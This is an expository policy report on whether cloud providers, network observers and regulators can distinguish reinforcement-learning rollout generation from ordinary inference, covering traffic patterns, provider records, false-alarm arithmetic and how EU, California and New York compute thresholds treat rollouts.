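The observer has to measure for long enough, because in its first 20 minutes the batch inference machine downloads 64 gigabytes and uploads 19 megabytes, the same amounts as the rollout worker that downloads full copies of the model. The batch machine's ratio of downloads to uploads then falls day by day, because it keeps sending text without downloading the model again, while the rollout worker's ratio stays high.

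Several ordinary design choices lower the rollout worker's ratio of downloads to uploads. If new weights arrive every two and a quarter hours instead of every 20 minutes, the worker uploads about 130 megabytes between full copies, and the ratio falls to about 500 to 1. If ten workers at one site share a download, the site sends ten times as much text for the same weights. With adapters, the worker can upload more than it downloads. With the strongest gradient compression that Li and colleagues tested, the example worker would download about 5 megabytes, a quarter of what it sends back.

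A high ratio can also come from model testing, because a machine that returns only test scores would have a higher ratio than any rollout worker. If the machine saved the full answers for researchers to read, its traffic could match a rollout worker's in both directions.

### Other patterns that encryption leaves visible

An observer can also count the addresses a machine communicates with. An INTELLECT-2 worker needed only the relays, a storage folder and a few coordinating servers, while a popular service has thousands of customers. But this contrast is visible only at the entrance to the service, where an observer can't see which machine answered each customer. According to Cankaya and colleagues, customers' encrypted connections commonly end at a gateway inside the data centre, which passes the requests to individual machines. Someone monitoring one of those machines might therefore see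 traffic only to and from the gateway.

The order of events may be more revealing. In an INTELLECT-2 run with shorter answers, the first trajectory file arrived about 10 minutes after the weights had finished going out, and the learner had enough verified trajectories for a batch after about 22 minutes. In the main run, with longer answers, this took about 29 minutes. An internet provider serving one of these workers would have recorded a large download, some minutes of almost no traffic, and then one or more small uploads. The same sequence repeated for days would be fairly good evidence of rollout generation, although each part could easily occur in other work. The sequence would be harder to find in asynchronous systems that return each trajectory as soon as it is finished.

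The daily rhythm adds less, because a service whose customers are mostly automated programs can also be busy all night.

Streamed answers leave the machine as a long series of small packets, paced by the speed of decoding, while a trajectory file leaves as a short run of full packets. At about 1,400 bytes of data per packet, the 19-megabyte upload needs some 14,000 packets, whereas streaming the same tokens one at a time would take 2.4 million. Steady streams to many addresses are good evidence that a machine is serving users who are waiting for answers. Their absence proves little, since customers can also request complete answers. File uploads don't prove that a machine is generating rollouts either, because batch inference and any service that stores customers' conversations also produce files.

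An observer can also use the opening messages of an encrypted connection to identify the software library that made it, through fingerprints called JA3 and JA4. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, lists this among the available methods. It could distinguish a person's web browser from an automated program, but it would help much less in distinguishing a rollout worker from a customer's program, because both could use the same standard library to transfer files.

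### Experiments on encrypted language-model traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, describe the relationship for modern web encryption as

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

When a service streams one token per message, an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an experiment by Weiss and colleagues, who used token lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

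McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds the target conversations without flagging others. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored at least 97 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the information was in the message sizes. One type of classifier averaged 97 per cent with sizes alone but only 72 per cent with timing alone.

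The researchers also estimated how the method would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that a classifier set to find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. For several other models, they projected that nearly every alarm would be false. They extrapolated these figures from a much smaller sample and advise reading them cautiously.

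For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models in 100 separate sessions and calculated 168 statistics from the packets of every exchange. A random forest identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the type of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7 per cent accuracy across six types. The researchers also recorded the encrypted requests that teams of two to five AI agents sent to the model. The classifier used these to identify which of 10 kinds of task a team was doing, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

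Encrypted traffic can also reveal which agent a person is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method that identifies the agent from the volume and timing of the traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, as 0.866 out of 1.

None of these experiments tried to distinguish rollout generation from serving. The work on token lengths and conversation topics has little bearing on that problem, because its methods depend on streamed answers and a dedicated rollout worker sends files. *NetEcho* (2025), which analyses these leaks in real services, notes that even when answers are streamed, an eavesdropper learns only the combined length of tokens that travel together. A trajectory file is an extreme case, with thousands or millions of tokens in one transfer. An observer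 who knew the format could divide the file's size by eight to estimate how many tokens the worker had generated, but could not tell what they were about.

The results on agents and their tasks are more relevant because they show that encrypted traffic can reveal what kind of work a model is doing. But a rollout detector could not reuse these classifiers unchanged. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed a closed world, in which every recording belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, so it would label traffic from a rollout worker as one of those classes. They also assumed that the observer could tell where each interaction began and ended, and they ran the models on their own server, whereas a commercial data centre handles many interactions at once.

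### Traffic from tools and test environments

Agentic rollouts involve more communication than rollouts on mathematics problems, because an environment has to carry out each action the model chooses and return the result. One trajectory may require dozens of these exchanges. The environment might be a game or a computer on which the model can edit and run programs.

Messages between a worker and its environment cross the network only if the environment runs on another machine. The INTELLECT-2 workers ran short programs in a sandbox on the same machine, so these tests caused no outside traffic. Jaghouar and colleagues expected harder programming tasks to need stronger isolation, and later models to use web browsing and other online tools during training. An observer might then see a worker exchanging short messages with many test machines, or sending requests to search engines and other services.

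Tool results can make the trajectories larger too. The household tasks that Gao and colleagues used had about six input tokens for each generated token. If the example worker had the same mix and returned every input token as a four-byte identifier, it would send nearly 80 megabytes in 20 minutes, instead of 19 megabytes. Its ratio of data received to data sent would fall to about 800 to 1 with full copies, 50 to 1 with deltas and 4 to 1 with an adapter.

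Customers' agents produce very similar exchanges. A programmer's coding assistant sends a request to the model, receives a short answer with an action to take, carries it out on the programmer's computer, and then sends a longer request that includes the result. This traffic looks the same at the machine running the model whether it comes from a customer's assistant or a training environment.

These agents also weaken the download-to-upload ratio as a sign of training. A commercial machine serving requests like the agentic ones at StepFun, with inputs about 250 times as long as the outputs, could have about the same ratio as a rollout worker that receives deltas if it did not stream its answers. Streaming them one token at a time would reduce the ratio to about 6 to 1. The observer could still look at how the data arrives, because customers' requests come in as thousands of separate messages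 while a delta is one large transfer.

The policy's repeated attempts at each task might provide another clue, because several sessions might begin with messages of identical size and then diverge as the model chooses different actions. The agent experiments suggest that a classifier could learn such patterns, but nobody appears to have tested this on rollouts. A company that evaluates its agent by running the same task several times would also produce this pattern.

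### Relays, shared storage and private networks

All these comparisons require the observer to know which transfers belong together. In INTELLECT-2, the weights came from relay servers, the trajectories went to a storage folder, and the coordinating servers were behind Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a very large number of websites. A single volunteer's internet provider could calculate the ratio by adding up everything the volunteer's machine sent and received. An observer farther away, who saw only the relays or only the storage service, would see only one side of the traffic.

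On grail, weights and trajectories both pass through the same kind of general-purpose cloud storage. This makes it easier for an observer to compare one worker's downloads with its uploads, but the worker and the learner never need to connect directly. The learner collects verified trajectories from storage about every six minutes. To link the two, an observer would have to match uploads by many workers with later downloads by the learner, among the traffic of all the storage company's other customers.

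Open networks may also reveal the connection through their record-keeping. INTELLECT-2 used a decentralised ledger, a shared record kept by many computers, to store information about the training run and each worker's contributions. Every trajectory upload triggered an event on the ledger, so anyone able to read it could have followed the run without monitoring network traffic. However, the entries identified workers by cryptographic addresses, and only the coordinating server could see their internet addresses.

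A large company doesn't need a public record of this kind, and much of its traffic may never reach the public internet. When the rollout and training clusters share a site, the trajectories and weights stay there. When a company borrows GPUs from a distant serving cluster, as in ROSE, they travel between the company's own data centres. Gao and colleagues put the capacity of such links at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues note that companies also encrypt this traffic, sometimes with their own protocols.

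On a 100-gigabit link, the example worker's full weight copies would use an average of 0.4 per cent of the capacity, its deltas less than 0.03 per cent, and its trajectory upload about one part in 800,000. If the link also carries customer requests, backups and other training jobs inside one encrypted tunnel, an outside observer may be able to measure only the total. The network's operator can still separate the traffic by machine, because it can meter each connection before the flows combine.

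## What can a cloud provider conclude, and how often would it be wrong?

A cloud provider can measure each machine's traffic, and it also knows which account pays for the machine and what else that account rents. These records may let it recognise a rollout worker that a chip sensor would classify as ordinary inference. How much it can conclude depends on which service it sells and whether the learner is in the same cloud.

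### What a provider has on record

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and conversations with providers to assess how far each kind of record can be trusted. Billing records are the most reliable, because a customer can hardly alter which hardware it ordered or for how many hours. A customer can falsify many of the identity records, which include names, addresses, payment cards, IP addresses and device identifiers. Power and traffic readings fall in between, because a customer could change them by changing the job, but the job would probably run less efficiently.

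A provider can identify rollouts more reliably by linking records than by looking at any single record. Suppose one customer rents two groups of GPUs in the same cloud. The first group shows the power dips and heavy internal traffic typical of training. The second seems to be running inference, but every 20 minutes it reads a large new file that the first group has just written to storage, and it regularly writes small files that the first group reads. The provider can record the accounts, file sizes and times without opening a file. These records would be good evidence that the first group is a learner and the second its rollout workers, though some of the second group could be machines that test each new version of the model. The evidence depends mostly on recognising the learner, which sensors can do well. If the learner is in another company's cloud, the provider can see only the group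 that looks like inference.

Records are useful only if someone examines them. In the United States, cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that calls their present knowledge informal awareness (CNAS, 2026). *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used advanced NVIDIA chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. Its use became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

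Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that this gives the developer and provider an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, so an outside party would need to check their records.

### Rented machines, managed inference and managed training

A customer that rents bare machines installs and runs its own software. The provider can observe the hardware, power, storage and traffic, but it has to infer the job's purpose from the signs described in earlier sections.

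In a managed inference service, the provider runs the inference engine and the customer only sends requests. The provider's software handles the text, so the provider could notice that the same tasks keep returning or that the customer asks for a probability with every token, though its contract or privacy law may forbid it to inspect the requests. Even without reading any text, it would have a record of each new model version, because its engine has to load the weights. A service that offers only a fixed list of models cannot host rollout generation, since the customer cannot install an updated policy.

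A provider can recognize reinforcement learning most easily when it sells it as a managed service, because the customer uses the service to generate attempts, submit scores for them and update the model. Cursor's training of its Composer model may have been close to this arrangement. *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, as supplying the distributed infrastructure for the model's reinforcement learning. Fireworks therefore presumably knew what its customer was doing.

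A firm that sells managed training may have better information than the company that owns the machines. The firm could rent its GPUs from a larger cloud, whose records would then list the firm but not the firm's customers. Heim and colleagues propose a scheme that covers companies that rent out flexible hardware but not services that sell access to preconfigured models. An overseer interested in rollouts would have to decide whether managed training services count as providers.

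### What the software layer knows: NVIDIA's Dynamo

Dynamo is NVIDIA's software for spreading inference over many machines. *Reinforcement Learning*, part of NVIDIA's documentation, recommends Dynamo for serving rollouts when many workers share the load. Dynamo routes requests, replaces failed workers, provides controls for updating weights and collects telemetry. The AI company Cognition used it across several clusters to train its SWE-1.7 model.

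NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* sets out how a training program updates a worker that runs vLLM:

1. The program requests a list of the workers that have reinforcement learning features switched on.
2. It tells one of them to pause generation.
3. It sends the location of the new weights with a version label, such as 42.
4. It tells the worker to resume.

Anyone with a log of these commands would see the same sequence repeat with a rising version number, and would not have to infer the pattern from dips in power. Requests from a training program can also contain clues, such as instructions to return token identifiers and probabilities or, with some engines, a storage address where the worker should upload extra records.

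But Dynamo's records do not cover the whole training loop. The training program controls the rewards and determines whether a trajectory is fresh enough to use. A provider could therefore see from the logs that a model changed 72 times in a day, but not whether anyone trained on its answers.

Rollout requests can look quite ordinary because they can use the same type of interface as a commercial chatbot. NVIDIA's *Dynamo serving for vLLM generation* explains that one extra line in the settings of NeMo RL, a training framework, sends its rollouts through Dynamo's standard front end. The update commands go directly to the workers by a separate route, which NVIDIA advises operators to keep off any public gateway. Someone who monitored only the front end would miss these commands.

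Whether a cloud provider has these logs depends on who operates Dynamo. If a customer installs it on bare rented machines, the logs belong to the customer. A provider could also be running inference engines for a learner in someone else's data centre. THUDM's *External Rollout Engines Roadmap* describes how slime, another training framework, can connect to engines that a separate system launches and manages, and then send them new weights. Those weight updates would be the provider's main evidence of training.

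### Each provider may hold only a fragment

If a developer rents its learner from one company and its workers from four others, each company has accurate records of only its own part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on the governance of such runs, suggests that the volume of data transferred and the IP addresses each job communicates with might reveal that separate jobs belong together, though this would probably be difficult unless providers share information. The paper covers training split into parallel parts that each compute gradients. A rollout worker computes no gradients, so its job does not look like training and is harder to link to the rest of the run.

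*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what combining providers' records would require to detect compute structuring, which means dividing or altering a job to avoid regulation. The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model. Each would verify its customers and record the hardware, running time and traffic of every job. Providers would then report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names. Seferis and Fist consider the technical part easy and expect the main difficulty to be political, since several countries would have to agree on one procedure.

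The proposal fits rollouts less well than pre-training. Rollout workers do not need a frontier-scale cluster. ECHO-2 used 76 consumer graphics cards for its largest run, so far more than ten companies could host a few workers. The reports would also probably leave the workers out. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection across providers depends on each host classifying its own jobs correctly. A host that correctly classified a rollout worker's computation as inference would have no reason to include it in a report on large training jobs.

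To find rollouts scattered across providers, the providers would have to share records of inference jobs too, including the outside addresses each job exchanges data with and the size and timing of large transfers. If machines at five providers all received a 64-gigabyte file from one address at the same time, and did so again 20 minutes later, the match would be easy to spot. Relays or general-purpose cloud storage would hide the common source, leaving providers to match transfers by size and timing.

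*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends making such comparisons with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In its basic form, the method needs exact matches, such as the same customer identifier or IP address, so it would not match two transfers of roughly equal size at roughly the same time. It would also miss a developer that rents through several companies with different names, unless the providers knew who ultimately owned them. Egan and Heim hoped that a US ownership-reporting requirement, due to begin in January 2024, would help with that.

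Competition law could also be an obstacle, because cloud providers are rivals. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by US authorities' view that companies may properly share information about cybersecurity threats. That precedent helps, but a list of customers' computing jobs is much more valuable to a competitor than a warning about malicious software.

### The privacy objection

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list workload classification among the field's unsolved problems and warn that governments or companies could use hardware monitoring to keep watch on people with legitimate purposes. Even a record with no code or text can be sensitive. It might reveal that a company began a reinforcement learning run in May and doubled its size in July, which competitors would want to know. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some detailed readings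 could expose facts about a customer's data, and the Energon attack identified the family of another user's model from power and temperature alone.

One reply to the privacy objection is that coarse signals can be enough. A provider can use its billing records to find the few customers with enough hardware for a frontier model and ignore everyone else. It can keep the readings to itself and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These customers are also companies, whereas data protection law mainly protects individuals.

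This reply is more convincing for pre-training than for rollouts. An order for tens of thousands of closely connected GPUs is a coarse signal, but a provider can infer a lot from it about what the customer intends. No hardware order indicates rollout generation as clearly, because a large commercial service needs much the same machines. The most useful coarse signals for rollouts are probably the sizes and times of transfers between accounts, which a provider can collect without reading any content. If those are inconclusive, the next step is to examine weight versions or the requests themselves, which makes the privacy objection much stronger.

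### Ordinary jobs that resemble rollouts

Rollout generation is normally lawful, as are the jobs a provider is most likely to confuse with it. The comparison below is based on how each job works, not on measurements.

| Job | Signs it shares with rollouts | Signs it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Batch inference | High load, large batches, interruptible machines, results saved as files | New weights during the job; many passes over the same tasks |
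| Synthetic data generation | The same as batch inference, often with several answers to each task | New weights during the job |
| Model evaluation during training | New weights at intervals, the same tasks each time, sometimes several attempts at each | Steady load between tests; a constant flow of full answers to the learner |
| Sampling many answers and keeping the best | Several attempts at one task, which a program or second model scores | New weights; uploads that contain all the attempts |
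| Services that update their models often | New weights every few hours | Tasks that arrive in one batch; GPUs that wait for the slowest answer |

Weight traffic should be enough to tell batch inference from RL rollout generation in most cases, because a company that summarises ten million documents has no reason to replace the model every 20 minutes.

Synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training material, can overlap with rollout generation. A company that generates 100,000 answers with a fixed model, keeps the best and trains a different model on them is clearly not generating rollouts. Suppose it instead trains the same model on the answers, uses the improved version to write the next 100,000 and repeats this every week. It is then generating rollouts with an update interval of one week, although on any given day the job looks the same as the first one.

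Evaluation is probably the hardest case, because it can happen in the same training run and use the same weights and tasks. The provider might tell evaluation from rollout generation by its schedule. A machine that runs for half an hour after every tenth version of the model and then goes idle is more likely to be testing the model than supplying its training data. But a company that tests every version thoroughly could keep its evaluation machines busy all day.

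A provider that can read requests may mistake a service that samples many answers and returns the best one for rollout generation. Sixteen copies of one question look like a group of attempts in GRPO, and the service may also have to wait for the slowest answer. But the service's weights stay the same, and its customer typically receives only one answer, whereas a learner needs all sixteen.

It may also be unclear whether flagging a frequently updated service is a mistake. Cursor's Composer, for example, is in commercial use while it is being trained. A provider would count a flag on Composer as a false alarm only if it had labelled the workload as serving rather than rollout generation, so any published error rate would depend on that choice.

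### Why most flags could be wrong

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy in sorting AI jobs by model architecture. They caution that a 5 per cent error rate may still be too high in practice, given what could happen to a customer whom a provider wrongly reports. The problem is worse when the type of job the provider is looking for is rare.

A hypothetical provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are rollout jobs. Its detector finds 95 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs.

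false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

The detector classifies 95 per cent of all jobs correctly, yet five out of six flags are wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of jobs correctly but be useless. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate if the detector still finds 95 rollout jobs.

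| False-alarm rate | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 16% |
| 3% | 297 | 24% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |

Rahman and Tajdari's training detector had a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. A rollout detector would face a harder task, so there is no reason to expect the same figure. They add that an operator can adjust how readily their detector raises an alarm. A regulator looking for hidden training might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, while a provider would probably choose a stricter setting to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A stricter setting would catch fewer rollout jobs. If it reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but missed 40 of the 100 rollout jobs, 86 per cent of its flags would be right.

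The proportion of rollout jobs matters as much as the quality of the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs were rollout jobs, the original detector would correctly flag 950 of them and wrongly flag 450 other jobs, so 68 per cent of its flags would be right. If only 10 were rollout jobs, less than 2 per cent of its flags would be right. A provider can get more reliable flags from the same detector by first narrowing the search to a group where rollout jobs are more common, such as customers who also rent machines that show signs of training.

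A single false-alarm rate also does not show which jobs cause the alarms, so a rate measured at one provider may be badly wrong for another. Suppose that 500 of the 9,900 other jobs are batch inference or something else as similar to rollouts, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 400 + 94 = 494 false alarms, or about 5 per cent of the other jobs. At a provider where 3,000 of the 9,900 resemble rollouts this closely, the same detector would raise 2,400 + 69 = 2,469 false alarms, and fewer than 4 per cent of its flags would be right.

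### When a second sign helps

One way to combine signs is to work with odds. Before any test, the odds that a job is a rollout job are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them:

odds after = odds before × (share of rollout jobs with the sign / share of other jobs with the sign)

The first sign appears in 95 per cent of rollout jobs and 5 per cent of others, so it multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99. This is the 16 per cent calculated earlier. A second, independent sign with the same rates multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361:99, so 78 per cent of the jobs with both signs are rollout jobs. About 90 rollout jobs and 25 others have both signs. If the provider requires both, it misses about 10 rollout jobs, up from 5.

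Independence here means that, among jobs that are not rollouts, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to have the second, and that the same holds among rollout jobs. Many of the available signs are not independent because they have a common cause. High load and the use of interruptible machines, for instance, both follow from having no user waiting, and batch inference typically has both. If 60 per cent of the 495 false alarms also showed the second sign, 297 of them would remain alongside the 90 rollout jobs. Only 23 per cent of the flags would be right, barely better than with one sign.

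The signs of a weight update have the same problem, because a large download, a pause and a burst of prefill are all effects of one event. Together they help rule out backups, but not an evaluation machine or a frequently updated service, because the model changes there too.

A better combination would be repeated weight updates and a steady flow of full answers to an account that runs a learner. The updates show that the model is changing, and the flow of answers suggests that someone is training on them. Synthetic data generation often produces the same flow, but without the weight updates. Evaluation has the updates but usually not the flow, unless the company saves complete answers in storage that the learner also uses. The provider has to know where the learner is to use this combination, which is hardest when a developer has split the run across several clouds.

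Repeating the same test each day adds less evidence than it would if the detector's daily errors were independent. A harmless batch job that resembles rollouts on Monday will probably resemble them for the same reason on Tuesday, so a detector that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again. If the errors were independent, a detector with a 1 per cent daily false-alarm rate would have a 26 per cent chance of flagging a harmless job at least once in 30 days but almost no chance of flagging it every day, so a month of daily flags would be overwhelming evidence that the job was not harmless.

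The provider can also ask customers what they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they intend to run, and that providers follow up when the classification is uncertain, much as banks ask about unusual payments. The 590 flags in the first example might come from only 50 or 60 customers, because one company often runs many similar jobs, so the number of inquiries could be manageable. A customer's explanation is useful as a second sign because it doesn't come from the telemetry, but it is much less useful if the customer has a reason to lie.

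## Which rules depend on recognising rollout generation?

A developer knows which of its machines generate rollouts, so a law that makes the developer count its own computing can cover rollouts even if nobody outside the company could recognise them. Outsiders need to recognise rollouts when a rule relies on a cloud provider or an inspector to separate training from inference, or when a regulator wants to check the developer's count. The laws in the European Union, California and New York rely on the developer's own count. Most rules that rely on an outsider to separate the two are proposals.

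### Laws that rely on the developer's own count

All three laws set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

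The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed instructions on what compute to count. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on model-generated data that is not publicly accessible, they should include the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded data. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

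The annex with these instructions doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts fit the description because a model writes them, they are normally private, and the developer trains on them. On this reading, a group of eight failed attempts counts in full, even though every advantage is zero and it contributes nothing to the update.

Developers may leave out model evaluations, the training of reward models (which score attempts), and experiments whose only benefit is what the researchers learned from them. Developers can easily separate evaluations from rollouts, but an auditor with only telemetry could not.

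The broad count applies when assessing whether a model poses systemic risk. For other models, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The annex doesn't settle whether this includes rollouts. A developer could argue that it excludes them, because generation happens before the update and the learner runs its own forward pass over the text.

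Whether rollout generation counts as training compute could determine who has legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, the legal term for the party responsible for the model, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company's learner does 20 per cent as many operations as the original training, and generating the rollouts takes another 27 per cent. The company exceeds the limit only if the rollouts count.

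The National Law Review reports that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In the text published by Counsel Stack, the count of training compute includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Rollout generation is part of reinforcement learning, so the natural reading is that it counts. But the definition does not mention generation, or synthetic data for other kinds of training.

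The California law also covers a developer who has started training and intends to exceed the threshold, so a company may have to forecast how much rollout generation it will do. This could be difficult, because answers can get much longer during training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word. The amendment removed both a test of whether the compute cost more than $100 million and a clause on models that learn from a frontier model's outputs. The cost test would probably have given rollouts more weight than a count of operations does, because GPU rental is priced by time and generation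 takes most of the machine time.

| Law | Threshold | Reinforcement learning | Generating training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | 10²⁵ operations | No explicit mention in the annex, but the general rule covers it | Counts if the data is not public, including discarded data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Counts | No explicit mention |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Counts | No explicit mention |

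Existing thresholds ignore the requests that a finished model answers for customers, but at least in the EU they include rollouts, because the guidelines count forward passes that generate training data. The claim in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) that existing thresholds ignore inference altogether is therefore too broad.

Customer requests that later become training data are harder to classify. When Cursor answers a programmer's request and then trains Composer on a record of the exchange, the guidelines, read literally, would count the forward passes as training compute. But Cursor would have done the same computation without any training, and the AI Act refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". Neither the Commission's annex nor California's definition addresses this case.

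*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical way to verify it. The European Commission can, however, demand information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could ask how many trajectories a company generated and how long they were. Those records would be more informative than a power reading, but they would still come from the company under investigation.

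### How much a count would miss without rollouts

Generating a token takes about 2N operations in a model with N parameters, and training on it takes about 6N. If the policy generates k tokens for every token the learner trains on, generation's share of the total is

share = 2Nk / (2Nk + 6N) = k / (k + 3)

| Tokens generated per token trained on | Generation's share of operations | Full total compared with the learner's operations alone |
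|---|---|---|
| ½ (the learner trains on each token twice) | 14% | 1.2 times |
| 1 (the learner trains on each token once) | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 4 (the developer keeps one token in four) | 57% | 2.3 times |
| 10 (the Commission's example of 100 samples and 10 kept) | 77% | 4.3 times |

One method the Commission accepts is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For reinforcement learning, this counts only the learner's operations, so the developer has to add those used for generation separately. The Commission allows an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the developer left out generation, the full total would be 33 per cent higher than the reported figure even if the learner trained once on every generated token, and 133 per cent higher if it trained on only one in four.

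These shares apply only to the reinforcement learning stage. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the learner added 1.5 × 10²⁵. The total would be just below the threshold in California and New York. If the developer kept one generated token in four, generation would add another 2 × 10²⁵ and bring the total above the threshold, to 1.15 × 10²⁶.

Generation can be a quarter of the operations and still take most of the time, because decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. This creates a difficulty for developers who use the Commission's other method, which estimates operations from the hardware:

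operations = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

An H100 GPU has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, the figure the Commission uses in its examples, 1,000 of them generating rollouts for 30 days would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If decoding reaches only 10 per cent of the peak, which is an assumption here, the correct total is about 2.6 × 10²³. NVIDIA's standard counter measures how much of the time a GPU is busy, so a developer who took utilisation from it could enter nearly 100 per cent and get a total about ten times too high.

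The estimates of 25 and 57 per cent leave out several sources of computation. Some learners, as in INTELLECT-2, run an extra forward pass to recalculate the probability of each token. This takes about 2N more operations per trained token and lowers the two shares to 20 and 50 per cent. Repeated prefill and rejected guesses in speculative decoding raise the shares. A second model that scores the attempts adds computation that is neither generation nor updating.

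For agentic tasks, the input text could matter more than any of these. The worker and the learner both process the task's history and tool results, but how much computation the worker needs depends on how much it can reuse from its cache. In the StepFun tests, reuse varied so much that the same tasks could require very different amounts of computation. The formula also ignores attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer.

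The share can be higher in practice. The INTELLECT-2 workers reportedly did 4.5 times as much computation as the learner. By the simple formula, they would have had to generate 13 or 14 tokens for each token the learner trained on. Discarded attempts and computation the formula omits may partly explain the high ratio, although the reported figure may not measure computation in the same way as the formula.

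### Proposals that permit inference and limit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let people keep using existing AI while stopping the development of much more capable systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would apply to new models trained with that much computation.

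Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running inference on existing models or training new ones. A rollout worker fits neither description well, because it runs inference on a policy that changes with every update. Inspectors who judged by the computation alone would class the work as inference and permit it.

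Suppose the learner in a run does 6 × 10²³ operations and the rollout workers do 8 × 10²³. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁴, which the agreement would ban if it counted generation. If inspectors mistook the rollouts for inference, they would count only the learner's operations, and the run could go ahead with approval. The same mistake would exempt a run one hundredth as large from both approval and monitoring.

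The mistake would be easier to correct in the larger run, because inspectors would check whether approved training used permitted methods and could ask where the learner got its data. They would not inspect the smaller run.

Scher and colleagues focus on training because they want to stop dangerous systems before anyone creates them. They acknowledge that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive controls on inference. They also warn that new methods that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning could threaten the agreement. Reinforcement learning with many rollouts already uses a lot of inference to improve a model.

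An earlier proposal would restrict communication instead of examining the computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for the text of prompts and answers but too slow for the gradients that chips exchange in distributed training.

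A limit on outgoing data would hardly affect a rollout worker, because the worker sends text and no gradients. A limit on incoming data might affect it, depending on how the weights arrive. The example worker from the earlier sections needs an average of 430 megabits per second to receive full copies of the weights but only 2 to receive a small adapter, so the same limit could stop some rollout systems and leave others alone. Some commercial services also receive large inputs, such as long documents or histories. Scher and Thiergart designed their scheme mainly for pre-training and say that future agreements may need to cover inference or the stages after pre-training.

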